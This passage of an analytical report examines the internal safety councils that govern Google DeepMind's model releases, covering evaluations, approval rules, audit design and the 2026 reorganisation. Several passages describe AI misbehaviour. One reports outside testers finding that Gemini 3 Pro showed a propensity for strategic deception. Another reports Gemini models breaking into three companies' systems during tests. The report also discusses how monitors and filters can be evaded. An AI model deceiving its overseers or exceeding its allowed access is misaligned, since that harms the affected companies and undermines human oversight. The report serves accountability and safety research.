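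The alert was based mainly on the experts' judgement and the model's general abilities. Google reasonably withheld the scenarios because they might help a real attacker, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a different group of experts would have reached the same conclusion. The evidence was also incomplete. Google's own staff ran no open-ended tests on chemical weapons and relied on outside testers for these, who had only interim results when Google published the card.

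Google then had to assess how close Deep Think was to the critical level. It wrote that it needed further study to determine whether the model had reached that level, and released it with safeguards suited to one that had. The safeguards were a cautious choice, but releasing the model before finishing the study was less cautious. Google evidently thought the safeguards were good enough to make a pause unnecessary. It did not report whether the RSC considered waiting.

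The next requirement was the response plan. Google described its likely contents in some detail:

- training and filters to stop the model from giving dangerous answers
- limits on how much each person could use it
- automated monitoring of use, followed by human review of suspicious cases, with weapons specialists among the reviewers
- penalties for abusive accounts, including closure
- continual attempts by Google's testers to get round the safeguards.

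The monitoring happens after the model has answered, so it can't stop a dangerous answer. Google argued that building such a weapon takes a long time and many conversations, which gives the monitors many chances to detect the effort. This argument seems reasonable for a slow, clumsy attacker but is weaker for someone who needs help with only one difficult step. To judge it, a council would want to know how often the monitors miss real misuse and how often testers defeat the filters, but Google published neither figure.

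Google also did not state who approved the response plan. The RSC seems the most likely approver, because it reviewed a safety case based on the same safeguards. The AGI Safety Council could also have approved it, since its remit includes weapons of mass destruction, but Google did not mention that council in the card.

Because Google couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, it also wrote a safety case, which the RSC reviewed. Google also mentioned the council in a general list of safety evaluations, where it wrote that the RSC had reviewed data from the assurance evaluations and "made release decisions". Weeks earlier, Google had described the council as informing such decisions rather than making them.

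But the list closely resembles passages in Google's other reports, so an employee may have adapted a standard paragraph without weighing the verb. The sentence about the safety case is better evidence because it concerns this model and a step in the framework, though it is vague about the result. "Reviewed" could mean that the RSC approved the case at once, sent it back, or had doubts that someone more senior overruled. Google has not published the safety case, the date of the review, or any conditions the council attached.

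The company was supposed to keep the safety case up to date after a release. In November 2025, Google reported that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level for weapons. If so, the safeguards that the RSC reviewed were stricter than necessary. Google did not say whether the council had seen the new analysis or whether the safety case had changed.

### Gemini 3 and the unnamed approver

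By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, Google had redefined the critical level for weapons. Under the old definition, a model reached that level if its help could substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Under the new one, a model reaches it if its help would add expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. The new definition also covers attackers with moderate resources.

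Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new alert threshold, although it scored clearly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on a test of virology problems. A model that was probably more capable therefore triggered fewer alerts. Google says this is because the new standard is closer to real-world harm. The explanation has some merit, since knowing the theory of a laboratory procedure is very different from carrying it out. Google considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro.

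The new threshold determined which later models would need a response plan. Google has not said whether either council accepted it.

The cyber alert remained in place. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks, nearly twice as many as the Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them without the shortcut. Google had expected these tasks to become too easy and had prepared 13 harder ones, each simulating an attack from start to finish, but the model solved none of them. Google relied heavily on this preliminary result when it concluded that the model was below the critical level.

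Google then reviewed and approved the launch through its "internal decision making processes". It did not name any council, forum or executive in the report. In the same report, it did name the committee that approved something much smaller, a 610-participant study of whether Gemini could manipulate people. This was its Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which has outside academics as members and a chair. This may be only because researchers customarily name the ethics committee when they experiment on people, and no such custom exists for releasing an AI model to the public.

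The omission also did not breach the framework. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level, so version 3.0 did not require the governance function to approve a safety case.

One finding seems especially relevant to the AGI Safety Council. Outside testers reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google said that its "internal subject matter experts" examined the result and thought severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its own situation. These experts may have briefed the council, or the council may have had no part in the judgement.

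That reassurance depends on the model's weaknesses, which can change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a success rate of almost 100% on three tests of situational awareness, which is how well a model can work out and use facts about its own set-up. No earlier model had solved these three tests consistently. The new model was no better at stealth, and its results on other awareness tests were uneven, so Google DeepMind placed it below the alert threshold.

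It also remained below the threshold for AI research, although it averaged 1.27 on a set of research tasks, where 1 is the score of a human expert's reference solution. In one task, it cut a training program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. The alert threshold is evidently higher than 1.27, but Google DeepMind did not publish it. Someone inside the company has to decide how far above the human reference score a model may go before it triggers a warning, and that decision probably matters more than many of the approvals that follow.

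The company did not mention either council in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, although it referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its general approach to evaluation. By then the cyber alert, meant as an early warning, had lasted through four models and become more or less permanent. The company responded with more testing and continued safeguards. A council might have approved that approach once, in 2025, and let staff carry on. If so, the later reports would contain no sign of the council even if everyone was still following its decision.

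There are few other places to look for a decision by the councils. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's framework page listed a full safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

### Releases that Google delayed or narrowed

Gemini 4 Argon is the best recent example of a restricted release. Google first offered it to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). On 13 October it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

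The RSC can recommend conditions such as a limited first release, which gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers can use the same model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists trusted access, including the Fairwind Program, among its safeguards, so safety was probably one reason for the restriction. But the product team or Google's security staff could have proposed it without a council's prompting.

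Google announced its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, described it as the company's strongest yet, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Google made it generally available on 10 November, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Both models reached the public exactly 13 days after Google unveiled them. If a council had ordered each delay after studying the individual model, the intervals would probably have differed. Identical intervals look more like a standard schedule, though two cases are too few to be sure, and a council could have helped design the schedule.

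Google described its safety work much sooner for Gemini 4 Argon than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) outlined the company's approach on the day of Argon's general release. In the longer safety report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. A finding of substantial acceleration would have triggered the approval rule for high-risk internal use, and outsiders rarely see decisions of that kind.

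Other delays and restrictions have ordinary explanations. In 2025, only selected mathematicians and researchers received the version of Google's Deep Think that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder reported that this version needed hours to solve problems, so cost and speed are enough to explain the restriction. There is also no evidence that a council delayed the flagship update planned for June 2026. Companies postpone models because of poor performance, a shortage of computing power or a safety problem found by staff.

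No known interview with Ibrahim, King or Legg describes a model that a council held back. The reviews that Google has chosen to describe, including AlphaFold's, all ended in a release.

### The test incidents reported in September 2026

Gemini models entered three companies' systems during tests, according to reports in September 2026. The models did the damage before anyone had to approve a release, so the Launch Review forum would not be the obvious body to examine these incidents. The AGI Safety Council would be a natural choice, since misalignment is part of its remit, and the RSC might consider what Google owed the companies.

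It is not known whether either council reviewed the incidents. Under version 3.1, someone had to decide whether the incidents justified an early review of the framework. Three break-ins do not automatically justify one. A mistake in setting up a test might require only better network controls, whereas a model that continued despite good evidence that it was attacking a real company would suggest a deeper problem.

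The most useful details would be whether testing stopped while someone investigated and who had the authority to restart it. A council that could halt a test would have power over development as well as releases. Nothing published about Deep Think or Gemini 3 shows whether either council has that power.

### What the silence can show

The lack of reported refusals is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its strength depends on how often a refusal would become public. Suppose the RSC had objected to ten models, and each objection independently had a 5% chance of becoming public. There would be about a 60% chance that the public had heard of none of them. If each objection had a 30% chance of becoming public, that figure would fall to about 3%.

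The lower rate seems more realistic for most objections. In its early feedback, the RSC might ask for another round of tests or a smaller first release, and the team might agree. The public would see only the final model. A refusal to release a flagship model that Google had already announced would be much harder to hide, since many employees would know about it and journalists would ask why the model was late. The public record is therefore moderately good evidence that neither council has openly blocked a major announced model, but it provides very little evidence about quieter influence.

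A council that had never objected to anything would leave the same record. Such a council could still be useful, because developers who know what it expects may fix problems before they submit a model, but outsiders could not distinguish it from one that approved whatever it received. Google could help them tell the difference by publishing yearly totals of the projects each council reviewed, with the number it approved unchanged, approved with conditions, returned for more work or rejected. The totals would also need to include projects that teams withdrew, since a team that expected a refusal might give up first. Google could publish all of these figures without naming an unreleased product.

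Alternatively, the Launch Review forum may make the decisions. Google's vague description of the Gemini 3 Pro launch is consistent with this, but the Deep Think card is evidence against it, at least for August 2025. The RSC may have stopped making decisions when Google DeepMind rewrote the framework that September, or it may only ever have advised the forum.

The approval record for Gemini 3 Pro could distinguish between these possibilities if it showed who signed it and whether they had a recommendation from the RSC. A disagreement between the two bodies would be even more informative. If the forum had released a model against the RSC's advice, the council's role would clearly be advisory. A cancelled launch would be harder to interpret, because the forum might have agreed with the council or might have had no choice.

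For Deep Think, the best evidence would be the first draft of the safety case, the RSC's comments and the final version. Google could remove the details about weapons and still show whether the council had asked for lower usage limits or closer monitoring. Former members could describe the council's discussions, although each would know only some of the cases and might have reasons to praise or criticise the company. The drafts would be more reliable because they were written before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

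## How independent the councils are by design

There are so few records of the councils' decisions that the best evidence of their independence is their design: who the members are, whom they work for, and what they can do when a manager disagrees. Most of the standards below come from the work of Jonas Schuett, a GovAI researcher who has written on how AI companies could design such bodies.

### Three lines of defence

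Banks and airlines often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this scheme to AI companies. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who must also manage its risks. The second is risk specialists, such as a compliance department, who help the builders and challenge them. The third is internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board of directors rather than to management.

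The builders of the hypothetical cyberattack model would train it to refuse dangerous requests, and risk specialists would try to get round the refusals. An auditor would then check whether the specialists had tried enough kinds of attack, whether anyone had pressed them to soften their findings, and whether the company had released the same model that they tested. The auditor would report the answers to Alphabet's directors. Without these reports, the directors would depend on executives, and Schuett (2023) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that executives might tell directors only what they want to hear.

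The councils' role looks most like that of risk specialists. The RSC advises teams and reviews their work, and Schuett described it as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles. The AGI Safety Council also advises, although its leader's research brings him closer to the people who build the AI systems. Schuett thought an ethics board could do an auditor's job only if it were organisationally independent of management, so a council led by executives could not.

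Giving the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) more power would not make it independent. Schuett counts a legal department as a risk specialist while it only gives opinions, but moves it into the first line of defense once it is responsible for the result. By the same reasoning, if the RSC approves releases, it shares responsibility for them, and somebody else has to check its work.

Alphabet has internal auditors, but Schuett found that such teams at big technology companies often neglect the harm AI could do to society. Google DeepMind has not said who carries out the yearly compliance assessment that version 3.1 of the safety framework requires, though auditors would be the obvious choice.

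In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used the three lines scheme, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. For example, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the survey was small and measured only perceptions. The three lines are therefore more useful for spotting a missing check than for predicting whether a company will have an accident.

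### Six tests

Most of the tests in the table come from *How to design an AI ethics board* by Schuett and colleagues, which covers the choices a company faces when it sets up such a board. The test about running the work under review comes from the three lines. The marks reflect public evidence as of early December 2026, so an arrangement marked "unknown" may be good or bad.

| Test | RSC | AGI Safety Council |
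|---|---|---|
| The managers under review do not control who joins or leaves | Unknown | Unknown |
| Members do not run the work under review | Unknown | Not met |
| It can block a release | Unknown | Unknown |
| It can report directly to Alphabet's board | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outsiders sit on it | Not met, as of 2023 | Unknown |
| It publishes its findings | Not met | Not met |

**Appointment and removal.** Schuett and colleagues say an ethics board is more independent if it chooses its own later members, because a company that picks the replacements can gradually change the board's direction. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of a member's decisions. Google DeepMind has not said who chooses the RSC's rotating members or Legg's colleagues on the AGI Safety Council. A fixed term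 would protect a rotating member who annoyed a product team, but if managers control the timetable, they can let that member's turn end.

The councils' independence depends on their leaders' jobs as well as on who controls the seats. All three known leaders are company executives, so their managers could reassign them without changing the councils' membership.

One test of independence is whether a council's members run the work it reviews. The AGI Safety Council fails this test because Legg has led technical safety research that his council may need to assess. The RSC is harder to judge. Ibrahim helps run the unit whose models the council reviews, but neither she nor King is known to manage a team that builds Gemini. Some other members may well manage one.

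Schuett and colleagues thought it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, but an outside board can sign a contract with the company. Their example was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what stays on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the board through a trust, several years in advance, so that it cannot easily threaten to withdraw funding. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta very little, but delaying a flagship AI model by a month could cost Google a great deal, so Google would probably be much more resistant to a contract that let an outside board block releases.

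An internal rule could still give a council real blocking power, but no current public rule does.

Schuett and colleagues consider a direct channel to a board committee that deals with risk ideal. Alphabet has had such a committee since October 2025. Some managers may contact it personally, but neither council is known to have the right to report to it.

In 2023, Google DeepMind described the RSC's members as senior leaders, which suggests that none come from outside the company. The AGI Safety Council probably has no outside members either, since Google would have had good reason to publicize them.

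Outside members can resign publicly in protest, an advantage that employees mostly lack. In June 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. An RSC member who resigned in protest would usually still work for Google and owe it confidentiality.

A body without a veto can still be hard to ignore if people outside the company hear about its advice. Axon's board published two annual reports, but neither Google DeepMind council has published anything of its own.

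### The people who wrote the rules

The councils' leaders also helped write the framework their councils were supposed to apply. In the acknowledgements to version 2.0, Google DeepMind lists King among nine people who led the work, and Ibrahim and Legg among 33 who made substantial contributions.

Legg helped to write the framework, which is normal for risk specialists, whose job includes drafting policies. People who draft a policy also know what its vague phrases were meant to cover, which is useful when a model does something nobody expected. But under version 2.0, Legg's AGI Safety Council also had to review how the company was carrying out the framework. If the alert thresholds were too generous, or if teams had found an easy way round a rule, the council would have had to report a weakness in a document that Legg had more reason to defend than an auditor would have had.

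Ibrahim and Legg are named in a list of 33, which does not show how much each contributed. They may have written whole sections or only commented on a draft. Version 3.1 has no acknowledgements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the overlap continues.

### What European and Californian rules require

Two recent sets of rules cover how AI companies assign responsibility internally. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and Google signed it. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the code or in another way. The Commission gained the power to enforce the relevant parts of the act on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

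The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code, requires a company's safety framework to include "a description of how systemic risk responsibility is allocated". Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The code separates four jobs: overseeing the management of these risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving independent assurance that it is adequate. This structure is very close to the three lines of defence with a board overseeing them.

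One accepted way to comply is to give the monitoring job to an executive who does not also run research or product development. That would exclude Kavukcuoglu, who runs both. Legg's research would make him an awkward choice, and King would be a more natural one.

In the governance paragraph of version 3.1, Google DeepMind says only that an allocation exists, but the code calls for an explanation of how the company made it. The published text alone therefore seems to fall short. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework based mainly on the code, with separate headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture. However, signatories must also notify the Commission's AI Office of their frameworks, and Google may have given the office a fuller account in private.

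California requires less detail. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Google meets the revenue test and presumably the computing test. These developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they approach "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of their safety processes, but the law does not require them to name a committee.

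Version 3.1 probably satisfies that requirement, and its wording is very similar. It refers to a governance structure "designed to ensure the robust implementation of the processes". The paragraph may have been written more to address the law than to tell readers what the councils do.

SB 53 also bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This should make the framework more reliable, but it may also discourage detail. If Google wrote that the RSC approves every release of a model at a critical level, an investigator could ask for the approvals. It would be much harder to show that Google had broken a promise that "the appropriate governance function" will decide.

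The law may help individual employees more than it helps the councils. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on severe AI risks, and must share their reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who prepared cases for the RSC could use the channel if a manager ignored a serious danger. But those directors might be Google's rather than Alphabet's, and a California employment law may not protect staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

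### OpenAI and Anthropic

Vague governance is common among AI developers. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found some provision for accountability in all twelve published safety policies. A stricter assessment from the same month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave seven of twelve companies zero for involving internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for having a board risk committee explicitly responsible for AI safety, and both received 90%. These scores measure what companies had written down by December 2025, before version 3.1 came out, so a company with good private procedures could still score badly.

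OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of board directors. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and not an OpenAI executive. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general went further, letting the committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On paper, the committee passes the tests of having outsiders, power to block releases and access to the board. Neither Google DeepMind council clearly passes any of these tests.

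OpenAI's history also shows that even the strongest formal power a board can have may not be enough. In November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly because directors thought he had withheld information from them. After protests from employees and the public, he returned within days and most of those directors left. Schuett is cautious about whether an internal auditor would have changed the outcome, but he uses the case to show how much directors need information that does not come from management.

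Anthropic puts much of the responsibility on one employee, its responsible scaling officer. Under the safety policy in force in late 2025, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, so outsiders knew whom to blame for a bad decision. But the officer was no more independent than Legg, because Anthropic gave the job in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

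The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the more independent part of Anthropic's design. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove some of its directors. The trust cannot easily stop a particular release, but it can replace directors who repeatedly allow reckless releases. At Alphabet, Page and Brin hold the comparable power, but they have a very large financial stake in the company.

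These descriptions of OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and 2025. In the months before the GovAI analysis of version 3.1 appeared, both companies published separate compliance frameworks that may have changed the details. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has about a page on who is responsible for managing risk, compared with Google DeepMind's single paragraph.

### The case for insiders

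A company could reasonably prefer a council of insiders even if safety were its only concern. A model's dangerous properties may be hard to see in a summary, and someone who has trained such models is more likely to notice when a test understates what they can do. Legg has thought about the risks of AGI since before he co-founded DeepMind. An outsider who knew as much and had no ties to a competitor would be hard to find.

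Insiders also hear about problems earlier. An outside board would probably see a model months after the RSC had given its first feedback, when the company had already spent a lot of money on it. Schuett and colleagues credit internal boards with this kind of access and with understanding how a company works. An engineer may also mention a worry to a colleague that she would never put in a formal submission to strangers.

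Seniority can matter more than a formal veto. If Ibrahim tells a team that its safeguards need another month, the team will probably take the month, because it depends on her for other things. Schuett and colleagues similarly argue that management takes advisory boards more seriously when their members are senior. The company might not act on even an excellent report from an eminent outsider who has no authority over budgets or staff.

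Secrecy also makes independent review harder. A reviewer of Deep Think's weapons tests might need to see scenarios that would help a real attacker, and every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats balancing information security and independence as one of the main problems in deciding who should do the auditing.

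These are strong arguments for having insiders review models, especially early on, but weaker ones for having only insiders. Ibrahim has authority over the people below her, which does not help if Kavukcuoglu or Pichai wants the model released. Legg's expertise helps him recognise a dangerous model, but it does not ensure that Alphabet's directors hear about it. Early contact with a team keeps a council well informed, but the council can also become sympathetic to the team after following its work for a year.

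Alphabet could keep both councils as they are and have its internal auditors check them. The auditors could check whether the RSC had seen the unfavourable results, whether anyone had overruled it, and whether the company had met the council's conditions, without having to decide whether a model was safe. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture auditors too, and that few people know both auditing and AI. But an auditor who found that a manager had suppressed the RSC's objections would have a recognised duty to tell the board.

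## Product pressure and the 2026 reorganisation

Google DeepMind's managers had strong reasons to hurry in 2026, because their best models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Journalists have described in some detail how this affected the company and its engineers, but they have found out much less about the staff who test models for danger, and almost nothing about the two councils.

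### The race to catch up

Gemini 3 briefly put Google ahead of its competitors in November 2025. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) counts three missed deadlines. Internal tests had found that the model still lagged behind its rivals in areas such as coding, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026).

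So Google held the model back because it wasn't good enough, and neither report suggests that safety reviewers contributed to the delay. The delay may even have helped them by giving them more time. But reviewers are in a harder position once an overdue model performs well, because each extra week of testing prolongs a delay that investors and journalists are already tracking.

Google was also losing people. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a Gemini co-lead, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals, another Gemini leader, quit in August to found a company. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google said that Dean's departure was unrelated to Hassabis's change of job, which it announced the same day. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a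 long time. Tired people on a late project are probably more likely to treat a safety review as another obstacle, although no employee has said publicly that this happened.

Some of the pressure came from Sergey Brin, one of the two founders who together control Alphabet's shareholder votes. In April, he told hundreds of employees at a meeting that Google DeepMind had to move faster. He has no executive title, but one of Cai's sources said he had used his influence to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human intervention. Google's safety framework treats models that greatly speed up AI research as a severe risk, and the AGI Safety Council would be a natural body to urge caution about them. There is no evidence that Brin pressured the council directly, but its members would presumably know what he wanted before they gave any advice.

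Decisions about Gemini have also moved to California. Kavukcuoglu left London for Google's headquarters in Mountain View in 2025 and now has a desk beside Brin's, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to speed up Gemini in a year when Google planned to spend up to S$262.5 billion (about US$205 billion) on AI. Google disputes that power is shifting. It told Nolan that much of Google DeepMind's leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its research autonomy.

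A Google spokesperson told Reuters in August that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at Google DeepMind, which may be the most important detail for the councils. Releasing a flagship model is surely a major decision, so if the spokesperson meant this literally, Kavukcuoglu can overrule both councils and the Launch Review forum, and only someone above him could stop a release he wanted. But the spokesperson was explaining how Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis would divide their work, and may not have been thinking of safety approvals.

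Commercial pressure didn't remove every restriction. Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for 13 days in the autumn, when it presumably still badly wanted to catch up. A short delay does much less commercial harm than an open-ended one, so this is only modest evidence that reviewers could resist a determined product team.

### The transfer of the responsibility team

The clearest sign of pressure on reviewing staff is a plan to move a team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported the plan in late August 2026 after seeing an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had told staff on 6 August that several "nontechnical" teams would join Google's corporate structure.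 If they meant this team, "nontechnical" was an odd description, because some of its work is very technical.

The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Both kinds of work can produce findings that a company would not want just before a launch.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the *Journal*'s report more fully. Members of the team feared that the move would compromise the independence of their research and make threats harder to detect. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which could stop them from asking the right questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would remain in Google DeepMind, but the company refused.

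The tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in which experts worked through attack scenarios with a preliminary version of the model, illustrate the worry about access. If the developers later gave such a model a tool for searching scientific databases, a tester who talked to them every day would probably hear about it and run the scenarios again. A tester in another division might hear about it only after the release, when the original results would apply to a weaker system than the one the public was using.

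This matters a great deal for the councils even if their membership stayed the same, because the test results largely determine which releases need approval. A manager could therefore weaken a review without changing the council that carries it out.

Google denied that the change would affect its safety work. It said many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The move could help a team that studies chatbots' effects on users, since it could learn from colleagues who handle complaints about other Google products and might have more influence as part of a larger group. But Google did not say how the testers would keep their access to unreleased models, which was one of their main concerns.

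The move could also make the testers more independent in one respect, because Kent Walker, the head of Global Affairs, does not have to deliver Gemini, as Kavukcuoglu does. Critics could fairly have complained if Google had put the team directly under the head of Gemini development.

But Global Affairs has its own conflict of interest, because part of its job is to persuade governments that Google's products are safe enough, and Walker is also Alphabet's chief legal officer. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* cites a November 2026 *New York Times* report that parents in North Carolina had sued Google, alleging that its AI encouraged a seventh grader to kill herself. If the transfer went ahead, the researchers who study such harm might work in the same part of the company as the lawyers who defend it against such claims. They might feel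 less pressure to approve a model quickly but more pressure to avoid putting worrying results in writing.

### What happened after the announcement

Google does not appear to have confirmed that the team moved. The *Journal* saw an internal email, and DIGITIMES and Blueprint for Free Speech described the transfer as imminent. Google defended the change when journalists asked about it and did not call it a proposal. The transfer therefore probably went ahead in September, but as of early December no public document or news report seems to confirm it.

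Google also has not said whether Helen King went with the team. Many of the 90 people probably worked for her, so if she stayed, she may have kept her seat on the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) but lost much of the staff whose findings the council relied on.

Nor has Google announced any change to the RSC itself, which Google DeepMind still listed on its website in late November.

It would be useful to know whether the Responsible Development and Innovation team was part of the transfer, because its staff prepare cases for the RSC. If it moved, Global Affairs employees may now present Google DeepMind's models to a Google DeepMind council. If it stayed, the council still has its usual source of information about projects, but some of the people who test for the worst dangers may be further from the council.

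The planned transfer is therefore evidence that the reviewers' staff are under pressure, or at least think they are, but not that anybody told the RSC to approve a model.

### Google's earlier moves

Google had reorganised its responsibility teams before, and in 2024 it argued for moving some of them into Google DeepMind. That year's first reorganisation involved Responsible Innovation, a small team that checked Google's internal projects against its AI Principles. WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that the team had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it. Google's *Building for our AI future* announced further moves that April.

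| Date | Team | Change | Google's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Responsible Innovation | Restructured after losing its leader | The work would continue in a stronger form |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google's research division | Moved into Google DeepMind | To be closer to where Google builds its models |
| Shortly before April 2024 | Other responsibility teams | Moved into the central Trust and Safety team | More investment in testing, clearer accountability |
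| Early September 2026, planned | AI responsibility team of about 90 | From Google DeepMind to Global Affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

In April 2024 Google wanted its reviewers near the developers at "crucial points in the development cycle". The staff who objected in 2026 made much the same argument. Google could say that circumstances had changed, since by 2026 it had far more AI products and needed to coordinate the teams that checked them. It might also have found that reviewers inside the lab became too close to the developers, but it has not said so. Outsiders don't know how many of the 90 people had arrived in the 2024 move.

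The 2026 transfer had a partial precedent in Google's Responsible Innovation team. That team was in the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of Global Affairs, so Google had already placed ethical review in the same division as lobbying. But the team's work was different. Much of the work of checking a proposal against written principles can be done from a description of the project, while testing a model for weapons risks requires the model itself and a good knowledge of how it works.

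WIRED spoke to four people familiar with the 2024 changes, and some employees wondered whether Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. A Google spokesperson declined to detail how the work would become stronger. The restructuring strained reviewers elsewhere in Google, and any effect on the RSC would have been indirect. It might have made the RSC more important if Google relied more on Google DeepMind's own reviewers, or it might have left the RSC with fewer colleagues to consult.

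### Military contracts and the missing reviewer

Employees have challenged the company more openly over military work than over model safety. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its contracts with military organisations, according to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024). They made up roughly 5% of the lab, according to The Verge's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. The signers also wanted a new body to stop military customers from using the lab's technology.

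The RSC already existed and reviewed projects against the AI Principles, which then still ruled out weapons. The signers may have thought the council too weak, or they may have known that it had no authority over contracts Google's cloud division signed with its own customers. Google does not appear to have created the body they wanted.

Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon contest suggests that some internal reviewer did have real power. The $100 million contest was to develop technology for swarms of voice-controlled drones, and Google withdrew on 11 February 2026, after the Pentagon had selected its submission to advance. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records showing that an internal ethics review had preceded the decision. Turner (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report in *Why I left Google DeepMind* and accepts it as a sign that Google's ethics reviews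 can sometimes stop a project.

The withdrawal came a year after Google removed the ban on weapons from its AI Principles, so the looser standard had not made every military project acceptable. If the records are right, the official reason made a project that ended after an ethics review look from outside like a budget decision, and an RSC objection to a Gemini model could be hidden in the same way. Bloomberg's account, as Turner quotes it, doesn't identify the reviewers. They could have been the RSC, but a cloud or government sales team may have entered the contest and used a different review.

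Two months later, in late April 2026, Google went ahead with a much broader agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks.

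That last term could undo part of a council's work. For example, the RSC might recommend releasing the hypothetical cyberattack model only with filters that block requests for working attacks. A military customer might have a lawful reason to want those filters removed, and Google would have promised to help remove them. If the model's safety case depended on the filters, version 3.1 would seem to require staff to submit the change to the governance function. Google has not said whether it applies this rule to classified work, where few of its reviewers could see what the customer was doing.

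Turner makes a related objection to the reviewers' standard, asking how Google can weigh a project's benefits against its risks, as the AI Principles now require, if it doesn't know what the government will do with the model. Hassabis has defended this test as a high bar and argues that the world has become more dangerous. A reviewer who accepts his argument could still be unable to apply the test if the government keeps its use of the model secret.

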